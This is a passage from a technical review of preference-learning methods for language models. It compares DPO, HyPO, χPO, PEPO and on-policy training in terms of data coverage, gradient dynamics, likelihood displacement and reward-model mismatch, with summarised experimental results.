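The comparison also depends on the bounded scores. Song and colleagues acknowledge that online RL would fail on the same example if the reward model could give the third response an unlimited score. They defend the assumption because developers routinely clip or normalize rewards, while DPO has no natural equivalent. Agarwal and colleagues instead assume that all the policies' log-probabilities are bounded. This lets them prove a guarantee for a family of offline losses, including DPO's, even when the data cover only the good policy. But the guarantee weakens as the bound grows, and the bound may have to be large for long responses because their log-probabilities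 are large negative numbers.

For off-policy data, the same argument works with the data's source $\mu$ in the denominator, but the condition for online RL changes. The data must cover the policies near the reference model, because the trained policy will be one of them. A dataset from a pool of very different models might not cover them. The reward model could then be accurate on the pool's text but inaccurate on the policy's, so a mismatch in the original preference data can hurt online RL too.

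### HyPO: a penalty on the model's own responses

Song and colleagues use the theorem to design Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), which adds the missing penalty to DPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{HyPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

At each step, HyPO computes the DPO loss on a batch of recorded pairs. It then samples new responses from the current model to estimate the KL distance and its gradient. These responses need no labels, because the penalty depends only on the probabilities that the current and reference models assign to them. In the example with A, B and C, even a tiny $\lambda$ would remove the ambiguity, because among the policies that fit the labels perfectly, the one that gives C a probability of about 0.12 has the lowest penalty.

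They tested HyPO on summarizing Reddit posts with two small Pythia models, and on general chat with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and UltraFeedback.

| Model and measure | Before training | DPO | HyPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B, win rate judged by GPT-4 | – | 42.2% | 46.4% |
| Pythia 1.4B, KL distance | – | 44.9 | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B, win rate judged by GPT-4 | – | 44.4% | 50.5% |
| Pythia 2.8B, KL distance | – | 69.0 | 49.0 |
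| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, LC win rate | 26.0% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, MT-Bench score (out of 10) | 8.10 | 7.75 | 8.09 |

The summarization results fit the theory well, since the KL distance fell by about 29% to 40% and the win rate rose. The chat results are harder to interpret. DPO lowered the score on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, and HyPO roughly restored it. But in the chat experiment HyPO, unlike DPO, also penalized long responses, so the KL term may not explain all of the improvement. Both methods trained only the last four layers of the model because computing power was limited.

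Generating responses also takes time. One pass over the chat data took 3 hours with DPO and 18 hours with HyPO on the same machine. HyPO still did worse at summarization than online RL with a reward model. Song and colleagues think their theory may therefore not fully explain the benefits of online RL, and suggest that a separate reward model might generalize better to new responses.

HyPO also can't supply information that the data lack. If C is actually the best of the three responses, HyPO's KL penalty will keep the policy from producing it much more often than the reference model does. Only a comparison involving C or a similar response could justify a larger change. The KL penalty limits changes that the data don't support, but it doesn't replace diverse data, which support more changes.

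### Offline training with less coverage

DPO and similar methods require global coverage, but offline learning in general does not. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) presents an algorithm that finds a set of reward functions that fit the data and chooses a policy that does well even under the least favorable one. The chosen policy can compete with any policy that the data cover, even if the data don't cover the others. Researchers call this approach pessimism because it assumes the worst about responses that the data cover poorly. Song and colleagues point out that this algorithm is too demanding to run on large language models.

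Huang and colleagues found a practical way to produce pessimism by changing one line of DPO. They argue that a KL penalty is too weak to do this because it grows only with the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's and the reference model's probabilities. Suppose the policy gives a response a probability of 1% and the reference model gives it $10^{-10}$. The ratio is 100 million, but the response adds only about 0.18 to the KL divergence. Their method, χPO, uses the chi-squared divergence, which grows with the ratio itself. The same response would add about a million to that divergence.

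The guarantee for χPO assumes that the responses in the data came from the reference model, so it is a poor fit for UltraFeedback, whose pool included proprietary models with unavailable probabilities. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) addresses this case with a method called PEPO. It splits the preference data into several parts and trains a separate DPO-style policy on each. When PEPO generates text, it gives a response a high probability only if all of these policies do. The policies will probably assign different probabilities to a response that the data cover poorly, so PEPO tends to avoid it.

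In tests on UltraFeedback, DPO's win rate against the starting model rose for a few passes over the data and then fell sharply, while PEPO's rose and levelled off. At its best, PEPO beat the starting Llama model 76.1% of the time, compared with 70.7% for χPO. For a Mistral model, the figures were 87.2% and 82.8%. The proof of PEPO's guarantee covers only the case where prompts and responses are entries in a finite table and the model doesn't generalize from one to another.

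### Generalizing to responses outside the data

The coverage problem is less severe than the example with A, B and C suggests, because real models generalize. A model that has learned to prefer correct answers to wrong ones, and clear answers to confusing ones, can recognize a correct and clear answer even if that exact text was not in its training data. The data therefore need to cover the range of features that make responses good or bad, not every individual response.

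Song and colleagues illustrated the difference with two simulations. In the first, there were 100 responses, each described by 16 numerical features, and the reward was a weighted sum of those features. The data covered comparisons among only the first 50 responses. These did not include the best response, but they varied along all 16 features. DPO correctly raised the probability of the best response, while the average probability of the preferred responses in the data fell. In the second simulation, there were 500 responses with no shared features, and the data covered comparisons among only half of them. DPO again raised the probability of responses outside the data, but the data gave no information about whether those responses were good.

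The first simulation is more encouraging for diverse off-policy data, because the model may learn about useful features from a pool that lacks the best response. It also suggests that adding sources helps most when they vary along features that the existing data do not. Real language models have no known list of 16 features, though, and it is hard to tell in advance whether a dataset covers the important ones.

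### How on-policy training improves its own coverage

The theory so far assumes that coverage is fixed. In on-policy training it changes, because each update changes the model that generates the next batch. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a simple version of this process. In each round, DPO fits a new policy to a batch of labeled pairs sampled from the current policy, while the reference model in the DPO loss stays the same.

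Let $r_k$ be the distance between the policy's parameters and those of the target policy after $k$ rounds, and let $C(r)$ be the worst coverage of the target by any policy within distance $r$. Leaving out constants and logarithms, their bound for one round with $n$ pairs is:

$$r_{k+1}^2 \approx \frac{C(r_k)}{n}$$

Better coverage gives a more accurate update, which brings the policy closer to the target. The policy then generates more of the responses the target would give, so coverage improves again in the next round. Kim and colleagues call this the coverage improvement principle.

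To see how quickly this can work, take $C(r) = e^{2r}$, which is the worst case in their setting, and start at a distance of 3. Choose units in which the batch size is 100. The formula then gives:

| Rounds completed | Distance from the target | Coverage coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 403 |
| 1 | 2.01 | 56 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 1.3 |

Four batches of the same size from the starting policy would leave the distance at about 1.0, because every pair would have the original coverage of 403. Batch size also matters. With a batch of 40 instead of 100, the formula gives a distance of 3.18 after one round, which is no improvement on 3, so the process never starts to reduce the distance.

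Kim and colleagues show that learning from the starting policy's samples needs, in the worst case, a number of pairs proportional to $C/\varepsilon^2$ to get within distance $\varepsilon$ of the target, where $C$ is the initial coverage. On-policy DPO needs roughly the larger of $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ and $C\log(R/\varepsilon)$, where $R$ is the limit on how far the parameters can move. Both methods need many pairs for high precision, but poor coverage multiplies the $1/\varepsilon^2$ term only in the first.

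The result depends on strong assumptions. The policy must be a simple function of fixed features, with one adjustable weight per feature, and the target must have the same form. Labels must follow the Bradley-Terry model with the true reward, and the target's responses must vary along every feature. With a biased judge, the policy would converge just as quickly to what the judge prefers. Fine-tuning a full language model changes the features as well as the weights, so the theorem doesn't directly apply, although the same feedback between policy and data could still occur.

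### What this implies for a fixed, diverse dataset

Kim and colleagues note that their lower bound also applies to responses collected beforehand from a different language model, with that model's coverage in place of the starting policy's. A diverse pool can therefore let offline learning reach a given accuracy with far fewer pairs. In the earlier example, pooling reduced the coefficient from 60 to 3.75, which would cut the number of pairs needed by a factor of 16. But the coefficient stays at 3.75 throughout training, so an on-policy method that starts with worse coverage can overtake offline learning on the fixed dataset once its own coverage has improved enough.

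The minimum batch size needed to reach that point grows with the initial coverage coefficient. If the starting model almost never writes a good response, even a large first batch may contain very few. Diverse off-policy data should be most valuable in this case, because another model may already write good responses that the policy has yet to produce.

The same paper proposes combining the two kinds of data. Half of each batch comes from the current policy, and the other half comes from a fixed distribution, chosen before training so that its responses vary along all the features. In theory, this mixture gets close to the target in two rounds, and the number of pairs needed no longer depends on the starting model's coverage. The fixed half makes the first update accurate enough to give the new policy good coverage, and samples from that policy then make the second update accurate where it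 matters.

Building that fixed distribution requires knowing the features of every possible response to every prompt, which is not feasible for a language model. A pool of different models is at best a rough substitute, because its responses differ in whatever ways the models happen to differ. The paper's experiments also don't show how well a pool would do. On summarization, on-policy DPO kept improving over five rounds while DPO on a fixed dataset levelled off early, but the starting model had written all the responses in that dataset.

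## What goes wrong when a model learns from responses it would not write itself?

Even if a dataset covers good responses, the policy may not learn to write them. What it learns also depends on how each training step changes the policy, and that change depends on how likely the policy was to write the response. The gradient of the DPO loss shows why this likelihood matters.

### The DPO gradient

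For one pair, let $m = \beta\,(h_\theta(x,y_c) - h_\theta(x,y_r))$ be the margin, so that the loss is $-\log\sigma(m)$. The derivative of this loss with respect to $m$ is $-\sigma(-m)$. Because the reference model is frozen, changing the parameters $\theta$ affects $m$ only through the policy's own log-probabilities. The chain rule then gives:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\beta\;\underbrace{\sigma(-m)}_{\text{weight}}\;\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)\big]$$

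The weight, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly a training step pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down. It depends on how far the policy has moved from the reference model on this pair, not on whether the policy would write either response. At the first step, the two models are identical, so the weight is one half for every pair, regardless of where the responses came from.

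The part in square brackets does depend on who wrote the responses. A language model computes a score, called a logit, for each possible next token and then converts the scores into probabilities. Training pushes a token's logit up or down with a strength proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's probability. The push on a token with a probability of 0.01 is therefore about ten times as strong as the push on a token with a probability of 0.9. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, use this relationship to break the DPO update down token by token. Off-policy responses contain more unlikely tokens, so early in training they tend to push harder on the logits than on-policy responses do.

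### Do gradients vanish on off-policy responses?

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue the opposite in *P2-DPO*. Their method trains models that answer questions about images, but their argument for training on the model's own responses is about DPO in general. If the reference model gives the chosen response a probability close to zero, the denominator in the log-ratio $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is close to zero. They conclude that the log-ratio goes to infinity, which drives the weight and the whole update to zero.

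This can't happen at the start of training. The policy gives the response the same tiny probability as the reference model does, so the ratio is 1 and the weight is one half. The weight shrinks only after the policy has moved far from the reference model. With $\beta = 0.1$, it falls to 0.01 when the gap between the two log-ratios reaches about 46.

That may still be too early, though. Suppose a chosen response has 200 tokens with a typical token probability of 0.22, and only its probability changes. Training produces a gap of 46 by raising the typical token probability to about 0.28. If the policy gives the tokens of its own responses a probability of 0.7, it is still extremely unlikely to write anything like the chosen response, but the pair now has almost no effect on training. So a weaker version of the claim is correct: the weight can fall to almost zero before the policy has learned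 to write the response.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that DPO can never teach a response that the reference model would never write, because the KL penalty would be infinite. But a language model never gives a text a probability of exactly zero, and DPO's loss doesn't enforce that penalty outside the data. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which also studies models that process images, reports nearly the reverse problem, in which the rejected response is already easy to tell apart from the chosen one. The weight DPO gives the pair often doesn't shrink enough, so the push against the rejected response stays large and noisy.

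P2-DPO did better on hallucination tests than methods that rely on human feedback. But its training pairs also contrasted clear images with degraded ones, and it added a second loss, so the result doesn't show how much on-policy data contributed.

### Better at ranking, worse at writing

Two experiments from 2024 shaped most later work on this problem. Tang and colleagues studied why online training beat offline training when both started from the same labels. They used four datasets covering summarization, helpfulness, harmlessness and conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models. An 11-billion-parameter preference model relabeled all the pairs and then acted as the judge in place of people.

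The policies had 770 million parameters. They trained with IPO, a relative of DPO that pulls the gap between the two log-ratios towards a fixed target instead of widening it indefinitely. Tang and colleagues measured each policy's win rate against a fixed baseline on 2,048 prompts and compared policies at the same KL distance from the SFT model, so neither method could win just by changing the model more. Online training generally did better at a given distance and reached a higher peak on all four datasets, with the largest leads on summarization and helpfulness. They then tested five explanations:

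| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The online data cover more responses | Save all the online data, shuffle them and train offline | Little improvement, except on Chatbot Arena |
| The offline responses are too weak | Train offline on responses from the final online policies | Only slightly better than the SFT model |
| Offline policies are poor at telling good responses from bad | Compare accuracy on the pairs with win rate | Offline policies were more accurate, but accuracy did not predict win rate |
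| The loss compares two responses | Use ordinary supervised training on the winner | The gap remained, except on Chatbot Arena |
| The policies are too small | Train policies with 3 and 11 billion parameters | The gap shrank, but slowly |

A DPO or IPO policy can classify a pair by which response has the higher log-ratio. The most surprising result is that offline policies learned to rank 60% to 70% of the dataset's pairs correctly, while online policies stayed below 50% and still wrote better responses. A policy can correctly rank responses it would not write itself by making the chosen one unlikely and the rejected one even less likely, but this doesn't determine what it will write instead. In online training, the policy currently writes both responses, so any change in their probabilities directly changes its output. It never gets good at classifying a fixed set because its training examples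 keep changing.

The first test also complicates the coverage theory. The shuffled dataset had the same prompts, responses and labels as the online run, and therefore the same coverage, but the policy trained on most responses at a different point than in the online run. Performance dropped only when the order was thoroughly mixed. For supervised training on the preferred responses, the shuffled data worked about as well as online training, so coverage may explain more of the gap when the loss doesn't directly penalize any response.

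The data in this experiment is less foreign to the model than the title suggests, because Tang and colleagues trained the SFT model on all the responses in the dataset, chosen and rejected, before preference learning. The offline responses therefore resembled the model's own, and the gap is mostly between fresh responses and stale ones. The test with responses from the final online policies is better evidence about off-policy data. Those policies had very high win rates, but an SFT model trained on their responses barely improved.

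Tang and colleagues also found that pairs with one response from the SFT model and one from an early online checkpoint worked clearly better than pairs from an early and a late online checkpoint. This fits the finding in *Tulu 3* that half-on-policy pairs improved the average result. Including at least one response that the policy might have written seems to help, although Tang and colleagues used small policies and did not try responses from unrelated models.

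### When the chosen response becomes less likely

In all of those runs, the probability of the chosen responses in the dataset fell during training, and it fell most in the offline runs. The DPO loss allows this because it depends only on the gap between the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term likelihood displacement for a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen responses while the loss also falls. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found the same fall on test data.

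The displacement is harmless if the lost probability goes to responses that are as good as the chosen one. This may be common, since DPO often improves models despite displacement. But Razin and colleagues showed that the probability can also go to responses with the opposite meaning. They trained small models on a single prompt that asked whether the model agreed with a statement, with one-word chosen and rejected answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and the probability of "Yes" rose sharply.

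A simple model of the arithmetic explains how this can happen. The network represents the prompt as a list of numbers, and each token has its own list. The token's logit is the product of the two lists, multiplied entry by entry and added up. Training on the pair moves the prompt's list in the direction of the chosen token's list minus the rejected token's. Suppose there are only two entries, one for agreement and one for emphasis:

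| Token | Agreement | Emphasis | Change in logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Never (rejected) | −3 | 1 | −4 |
| Yes | 2 | 0 | +2 |

"No" minus "Never" is (1, −1), which points towards agreement because "Never" expresses stronger disagreement than "No". The update moves "No" two points further ahead of "Never", but it also raises "Yes" above both. In Razin and colleagues' theory, this happens because the chosen and rejected responses are too similar. The part they share cancels out, and the small remaining difference can point towards an unwanted response.

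For longer responses they measure similarity with the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If $H_c$ and $H_r$ are the sums of the network's internal representations over the tokens of the two responses, the score is:

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H_c, H_r\rangle - \lVert H_c\rVert^2$$

When models were trained on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different scores, the chosen responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in the groups with the lowest scores. Simpler measures, such as how many edits it takes to turn one response into the other, did not predict displacement.

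On-policy data can cause these problems too, and it produced the worst case in the paper. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO to prefer refusals among its own responses to unsafe prompts, and its refusal rate on those prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. For over 70% of the prompts in their datasets, both responses were refusals, so the model was learning to prefer one refusal to another, and probability moved to harmful answers. When they instead used human-labeled responses from a varied set of other models, the chosen responses became more likely and the refusal rate did not fall. Two samples from one model are often alike, and a pool of models can supply pairs that differ more clearly, though in safety data the model may then learn a difference in style.

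A chosen response can also lose probability simply because the policy already implies too high a win rate for it. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) proves that a DPO step raises a response's probability if the response wins more of its comparisons than the current policy implies, and lowers it otherwise. For example, if a response should win 60% of the time but earlier steps pushed the policy's implied win rate above that, the next step lowers the response's probability.

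### Pushing down responses that are already unlikely

Off-policy data cause a separate problem, which Ren and Sutherland call the squeezing effect. It occurs when training lowers the probability of a response that the policy was already unlikely to write. A training step that lowers the logit of a token with probability $p$ by $1-p$ also raises every other token's logit in proportion to that other token's probability. The most likely token's logit rises the most, so it gains probability from almost all the other tokens.

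Suppose there are four possible tokens, and compare one large step against the least likely token with one against the most likely:

| Token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.01 |

Pushing down D, which had a probability of only 0.01, nearly halves the probabilities of B and C and shifts what they lose to A. If a good answer begins with B, the policy becomes less likely to give it, even though no label marked B as bad. Pushing down A instead spreads probability among the alternatives. Rejected responses that the policy wrote tend to consist of tokens like A, while those from another model contain more tokens like D.

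The push on the chosen response partly offsets this. At the first token where the two responses differ, the preceding text is the same for both, so the side effects on all other tokens cancel exactly. After that, the preceding texts differ and the side effects no longer cancel exactly. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that the effect is more complicated in a full language model and leave a detailed analysis to later work.

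Their experiments fit the account, however. They tracked various responses similar to the chosen and rejected ones during off-policy DPO, and none became more likely. The researchers suggest the probability went to whatever the policy already favored, which could explain why some models repeat the same phrases after preference learning. The fall in probability was also larger when the model had more supervised training before DPO, as the theory predicts, because supervised training concentrates the model's probabilities.

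*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) tests this more directly by making the rejected responses more likely under the policy before DPO begins, so that DPO no longer pushes down improbable responses. Other responses then lost probability more slowly. This can't fully solve the problem, because Tang and colleagues' SFT model had also trained on both responses in each pair, and the winning responses still became less likely.

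### Is it better not to push responses down?

The other founding experiment suggests that training only on the chosen responses is usually worse, even though it avoids the trouble caused by pushing responses down. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) separated two features that earlier comparisons had often mixed together: whether a method samples new responses from the policy, and whether it has a "negative gradient", meaning that it lowers the probability of some responses.

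| | Pushes some responses down | Only pushes responses up |
|---|---|---|
| Samples from the policy | PPO and REINFORCE, two reinforcement learning algorithms | Sampling several responses and imitating the best |
| Uses a fixed dataset | DPO and IPO | Imitating the chosen responses |

They compared representatives of these families on three levels of problem. The simplest were bandit problems, in which the policy picks one option from a fixed list and the researchers know every reward. Next came synthetic language tasks, where they could control how the training data, the reference model and the best responses related to each other. The last were full-scale tasks built from two preference datasets, UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm.

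Methods that used on-policy sampling or a negative gradient generally beat methods that used neither, and combining the two helped most. When the reference model was already likely to write the best responses, imitating the chosen responses could work well enough. On-policy sampling helped when the reference model was unlikely to write the best responses, and a negative gradient helped when the preference data were also far from what that model writes.

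Tajwar and colleagues explain this by how quickly each method moves probability. Imitation is what they call mode-covering. It raises the probability of all the good responses in the data together and takes probability away from bad responses only indirectly. Methods with on-policy sampling or a negative gradient are mode-seeking, which means they can quickly concentrate on some of the good responses and abandon the bad ones. Concentrating this quickly can leave out other good responses, which is a drawback for a developer who wants varied answers.

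This finding is compatible with Ren and Sutherland's, even though Tajwar and colleagues recommend a negative gradient for the kind of data on which squeezing should be worst. Tajwar and colleagues compare DPO with imitation on the same data, while Ren and Sutherland compare off-policy DPO with on-policy DPO. DPO on other models' responses can be better than imitating those responses and still be worse than on-policy DPO.

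*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) examined the upward and downward pushes in off-policy DPO separately. The upward push caused most of the policy's movement towards the responses in the data. The downward push had a clear effect only on responses outside the training distribution, and only later in training, which suggests that it may help DPO generalize better than supervised fine-tuning. Each push also limited the other, so removing either might create new problems.

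### When the reference model ranks the pair the wrong way round

The reference model also affects how much the policy learns from each pair. Let $\Delta_\theta = \log\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \log\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)$, which is positive when the policy is more likely to write the chosen response than the rejected one, and let $\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ be the same quantity for the reference model. The DPO margin is then:

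$$m = \beta\,(\Delta_\theta - \Delta_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

If the reference model gives the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one, $\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is negative, and the policy can have a positive margin while still giving the rejected response a higher probability. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, call this premature satisfaction. In their example, $\beta = 1$, $\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}} = -3$ and $\Delta_\theta = -1$. The policy is still about 2.7 times as likely to write the rejected response, but the weight on the pair has already fallen from 0.5 to 0.119.

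With $\beta = 0.1$, a more common setting, the weight in this example would be about 0.45, so this small gap would hardly matter. But the gaps in real data are far larger. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a standard deviation of 46.69 for $\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$, measured for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a version of UltraFeedback.

Yang and colleagues wanted to know how often the original objective would correct a wrong ranking. Its best policy satisfies:

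$$\Delta_{\pi^*} = \Delta_{\mathrm{ref}} + \frac{r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)}{\beta}$$

They argue that DPO implicitly assumes the best policy ranks the chosen response higher. The reward term averaged 0.20, far smaller than the spread in $\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and the assumption failed for 45.5% of the pairs. They conclude that DPO and the original objective have different goals on those pairs.

The conclusion seems too strong. They acknowledge in an appendix that the algebra behind DPO holds whether or not the assumption does. If the data recorded how often labelers prefer each response, and those preferences followed the Bradley-Terry model, the DPO loss would be lowest when $m$ equals the true difference in reward. The model would then rank the two responses as the original objective's best policy does, even if that puts the rejected response first. The two goals conflict when each pair has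 only one label, because DPO can then always lower its loss by widening the margin. But this also happens on pairs that satisfy the assumption. The 45.5% figure is better evidence of a weakness in the original objective, which at this value of $\beta$ leaves nearly half of the reference model's rankings the wrong way round.

It is also not evidence against off-policy data in particular, because the responses in that version of UltraFeedback came from Llama-3-8B-Instruct itself. When a model writes both responses and something else judges them, we should expect the model to give the losing response a higher probability fairly often. Yuan and colleagues measured the original UltraFeedback, which has responses from other models, under three reference models based on Llama-3-8B. Even with the strongest, which had already been through preference learning, $\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ was negative for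 about 45% of pairs. Responses from other models could still make the gaps larger, but neither paper tests this.

Length probably explains some of the wrong rankings, because longer responses almost always have lower log-probabilities. At a typical token probability of 0.7, a chosen response 130 tokens longer than the rejected one gives a $\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ of about −46, so the reference model may rank it lower only because it is longer.

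Both papers also tried to show that the distortion lowers performance. Yang and colleagues deliberately damaged the reference model by training it on the rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data. They then ran DPO from that model on the remaining pairs, and compared the results with those from a loss with an extra margin that keeps the weight from shrinking too soon.

| Share of data used to damage the reference | Assumption fails | LC win rate, DPO | LC win rate, modified loss |
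|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 52.9% | 17.2% | 27.6% |
| 30% | 56.8% | 15.5% | 27.4% |
| 40% | 60.0% | 16.0% | 24.3% |

The damaged model was also the starting policy, so DPO's low scores don't come only from a bad reference. The comparison with the modified loss is fairer, since both methods started from that model. With an undamaged reference and a different judge, the modified loss scored only 1.5 points higher than DPO (26.6% to 25.1%).

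Yuan and colleagues made a smaller change by treating $\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ as zero whenever it was negative. They call this method HyPO, but it is unrelated to Song and colleagues' method of the same name. The policy correctly ranked 55.9% of held-out pairs by raw probability after training with DPO, and 60.4% with the change. Better ranking alone is weak evidence of a better model, given Tang and colleagues' results, but the judge also preferred the new model's responses to the DPO model's in 55.9% of comparisons. The distortion therefore appears real but moderate with an ordinary reference model.

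### Reward models can have the same problem

Training a reward model on the off-policy pairs avoids DPO's particular difficulties, but the reward model may be inaccurate on the policy's own responses, as the theory of coverage suggests. Tang and colleagues' preference models were more accurate than policies of the same size, but their accuracy fell as training moved the policy away from the original dataset. This was probably one reason even the online policies eventually got worse.

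*RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, found that a reward model's origin also matters. The paper used 17 reward models to train the Tülu 3 8B SFT model with PPO. The SFT model averaged 54.1 across nine tasks before this training, and the version of Tülu 3 trained with DPO averaged 60.3. The reward models that shared the policy's lineage had benchmark scores ranging from 49.8 to 68.5, but most of them brought the policy to about the DPO model's level, and the best brought it higher.

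Performance dropped significantly when the reward model and the policy started from different models. This happened even with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which shares a base model with Tülu 3 8B and differs only in its later training. Some of the reward models with the highest benchmark scores hardly improved the policy. Training the reward model on a different set of prompts from the policy's also hurt performance, though less. The drop remained when the developers repeated these runs with a weaker KL penalty.

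The same mismatch did little harm when the developers used reward models only to pick the best of 16 responses from the SFT model. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores and results on this task had a correlation of 0.87. Picking from a fixed set limits the damage a wrong score can do, whereas PPO keeps changing the policy towards whatever scores well, including responses the reward model overrates. *RewardBench 2* doesn't establish why lineage matters, and it varied where the reward models came from, not who wrote the responses in their training data. For PPO, it advises developers to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model and apply it to a model from the policy's own lineage, instead of downloading the finished reward model.

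## Do models with less training gain more from off-policy data?

Off-policy data can do harm because the policy would rarely write the responses itself. A weak model might still learn more from other models' responses than from its own, because few of its own are good. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests this idea most directly. An August 2025 version of the paper was titled *Diversity First, Quality Later*, which fairly summarizes its advice for models with little training.

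### Two rounds of training in four orders

The experiments began with three models. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had gone through Meta's full post-training, including preference learning, while Zephyr-7B had only had supervised fine-tuning. Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters, was the smallest and weakest of the three.

Each model trained with DPO for two rounds. In an off-policy round, it learned from the responses stored in UltraFeedback. In an on-policy round, it first wrote two responses of its own to each UltraFeedback prompt and then learned from those. PairRM, a small model built to compare two responses, labeled both kinds of pairs, so the judge was the same throughout. At the start of each round, the current checkpoint became the reference model. Sun and colleagues tried all four orders and measured LC win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0:

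| Training | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Off-policy | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| On-policy | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Off-policy, then off-policy | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Off-policy, then on-policy | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| On-policy, then off-policy | 36.4% | 22.2% | 5.7% |
| On-policy, then on-policy | 44.5% | 19.2% | 5.6% |

In the first round, Llama-3 gained 9.5 points from its own responses and 3.1 from the stored ones. Zephyr gained more from stored responses (12.7 points) than from its own (5.6). Phi-2 hardly changed with stored responses and got worse with its own.

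After a round of off-policy training, Zephyr gained 12.5 points from training on its own responses, more than twice what it gained from them at the start. It reached 33.3% this way, compared with 19.2% after two on-policy rounds. Llama-3 did best when trained on its own responses in both rounds, and starting with off-policy responses instead lowered its score by about 4 points.

Zephyr also did much better with off-policy data first and on-policy data second than with the reverse order (33.3% against 22.2%). Changing the order changed the on-policy data too, because the current checkpoint generates those responses. In the better run, they came from a model that had already improved, which is probably a large part of why the order matters.

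### Why the best data might change during training

Sun and colleagues explain these results by dividing preference learning into two stages. In the first, preference injection, the model performs poorly and rarely generates responses that the judge would score highly, so it benefits most from diverse data with a wide range of good and bad answers. In the second, preference fine-tuning, the model can already generate good responses and benefits most from high-quality pairs. On this account, Llama-3 was in the second stage from the beginning, Phi-2 never left the first, and Zephyr moved from the first to the second during its off-policy round.

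Sampling from a weak model can be very unproductive because a preference label separates good answers from bad only when a pair contains one of each. Suppose a model gives a good answer to a certain kind of prompt 1% of the time. Only about 2% of its pairs will contain exactly one good answer (2 × 0.01 × 0.99). If 30% of stored responses are good, 42% of random stored pairs will contain exactly one. Once the model itself gives good answers 30% of the time, its own pairs are just as informative, and they also contain the mistakes it currently makes.

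This resembles the theory of coverage, in which on-policy rounds help only if each batch is large enough for the starting model's coverage. Kim and colleagues also cite earlier worst-case proofs that any learner starting from a given model, online or offline, needs roughly as many samples as the model's coverage coefficient. Those proofs use a model that chooses between two options and is so unlikely to pick the better one that it may never try it.

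However, coverage improves gradually, and the theory doesn't require two separate stages. Sun and colleagues describe the change as a continuous transition and suggest that later work could blend the two kinds of data more smoothly instead of switching between them.

### Better responses with less variety

Other models wrote UltraFeedback's responses, which also vary more in style and quality than Zephyr's. To find out which difference matters, Sun and colleagues built a third dataset, in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote two responses to each UltraFeedback prompt and PairRM labeled them. These pairs are off-policy for Zephyr, like UltraFeedback's, but a single model wrote both responses, as in on-policy data.

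They checked the quality of the new dataset by asking GPT-4 Turbo to compare a random Llama-3 response with the chosen UltraFeedback response on 805 prompts. The Llama-3 response had an LC win rate of 58.8%, even though it competed against the better response in each stored pair. Zephyr then trained on each dataset, either from its SFT checkpoint or after a round on UltraFeedback:

| Source of the responses | Gain from the SFT checkpoint | Gain after an off-policy round |
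|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback's pool | 12.7 points | 3.0 points |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 5.4 points | 8.6 points |
| Zephyr itself | 5.6 points | 12.5 points |

In the first round, Zephyr reached only 13.5% with Llama-3's responses, about the same as with its own. This is good evidence that higher quality alone didn't make UltraFeedback useful at that point. It also counts against the idea that a weak model just needs a stronger one to learn from.

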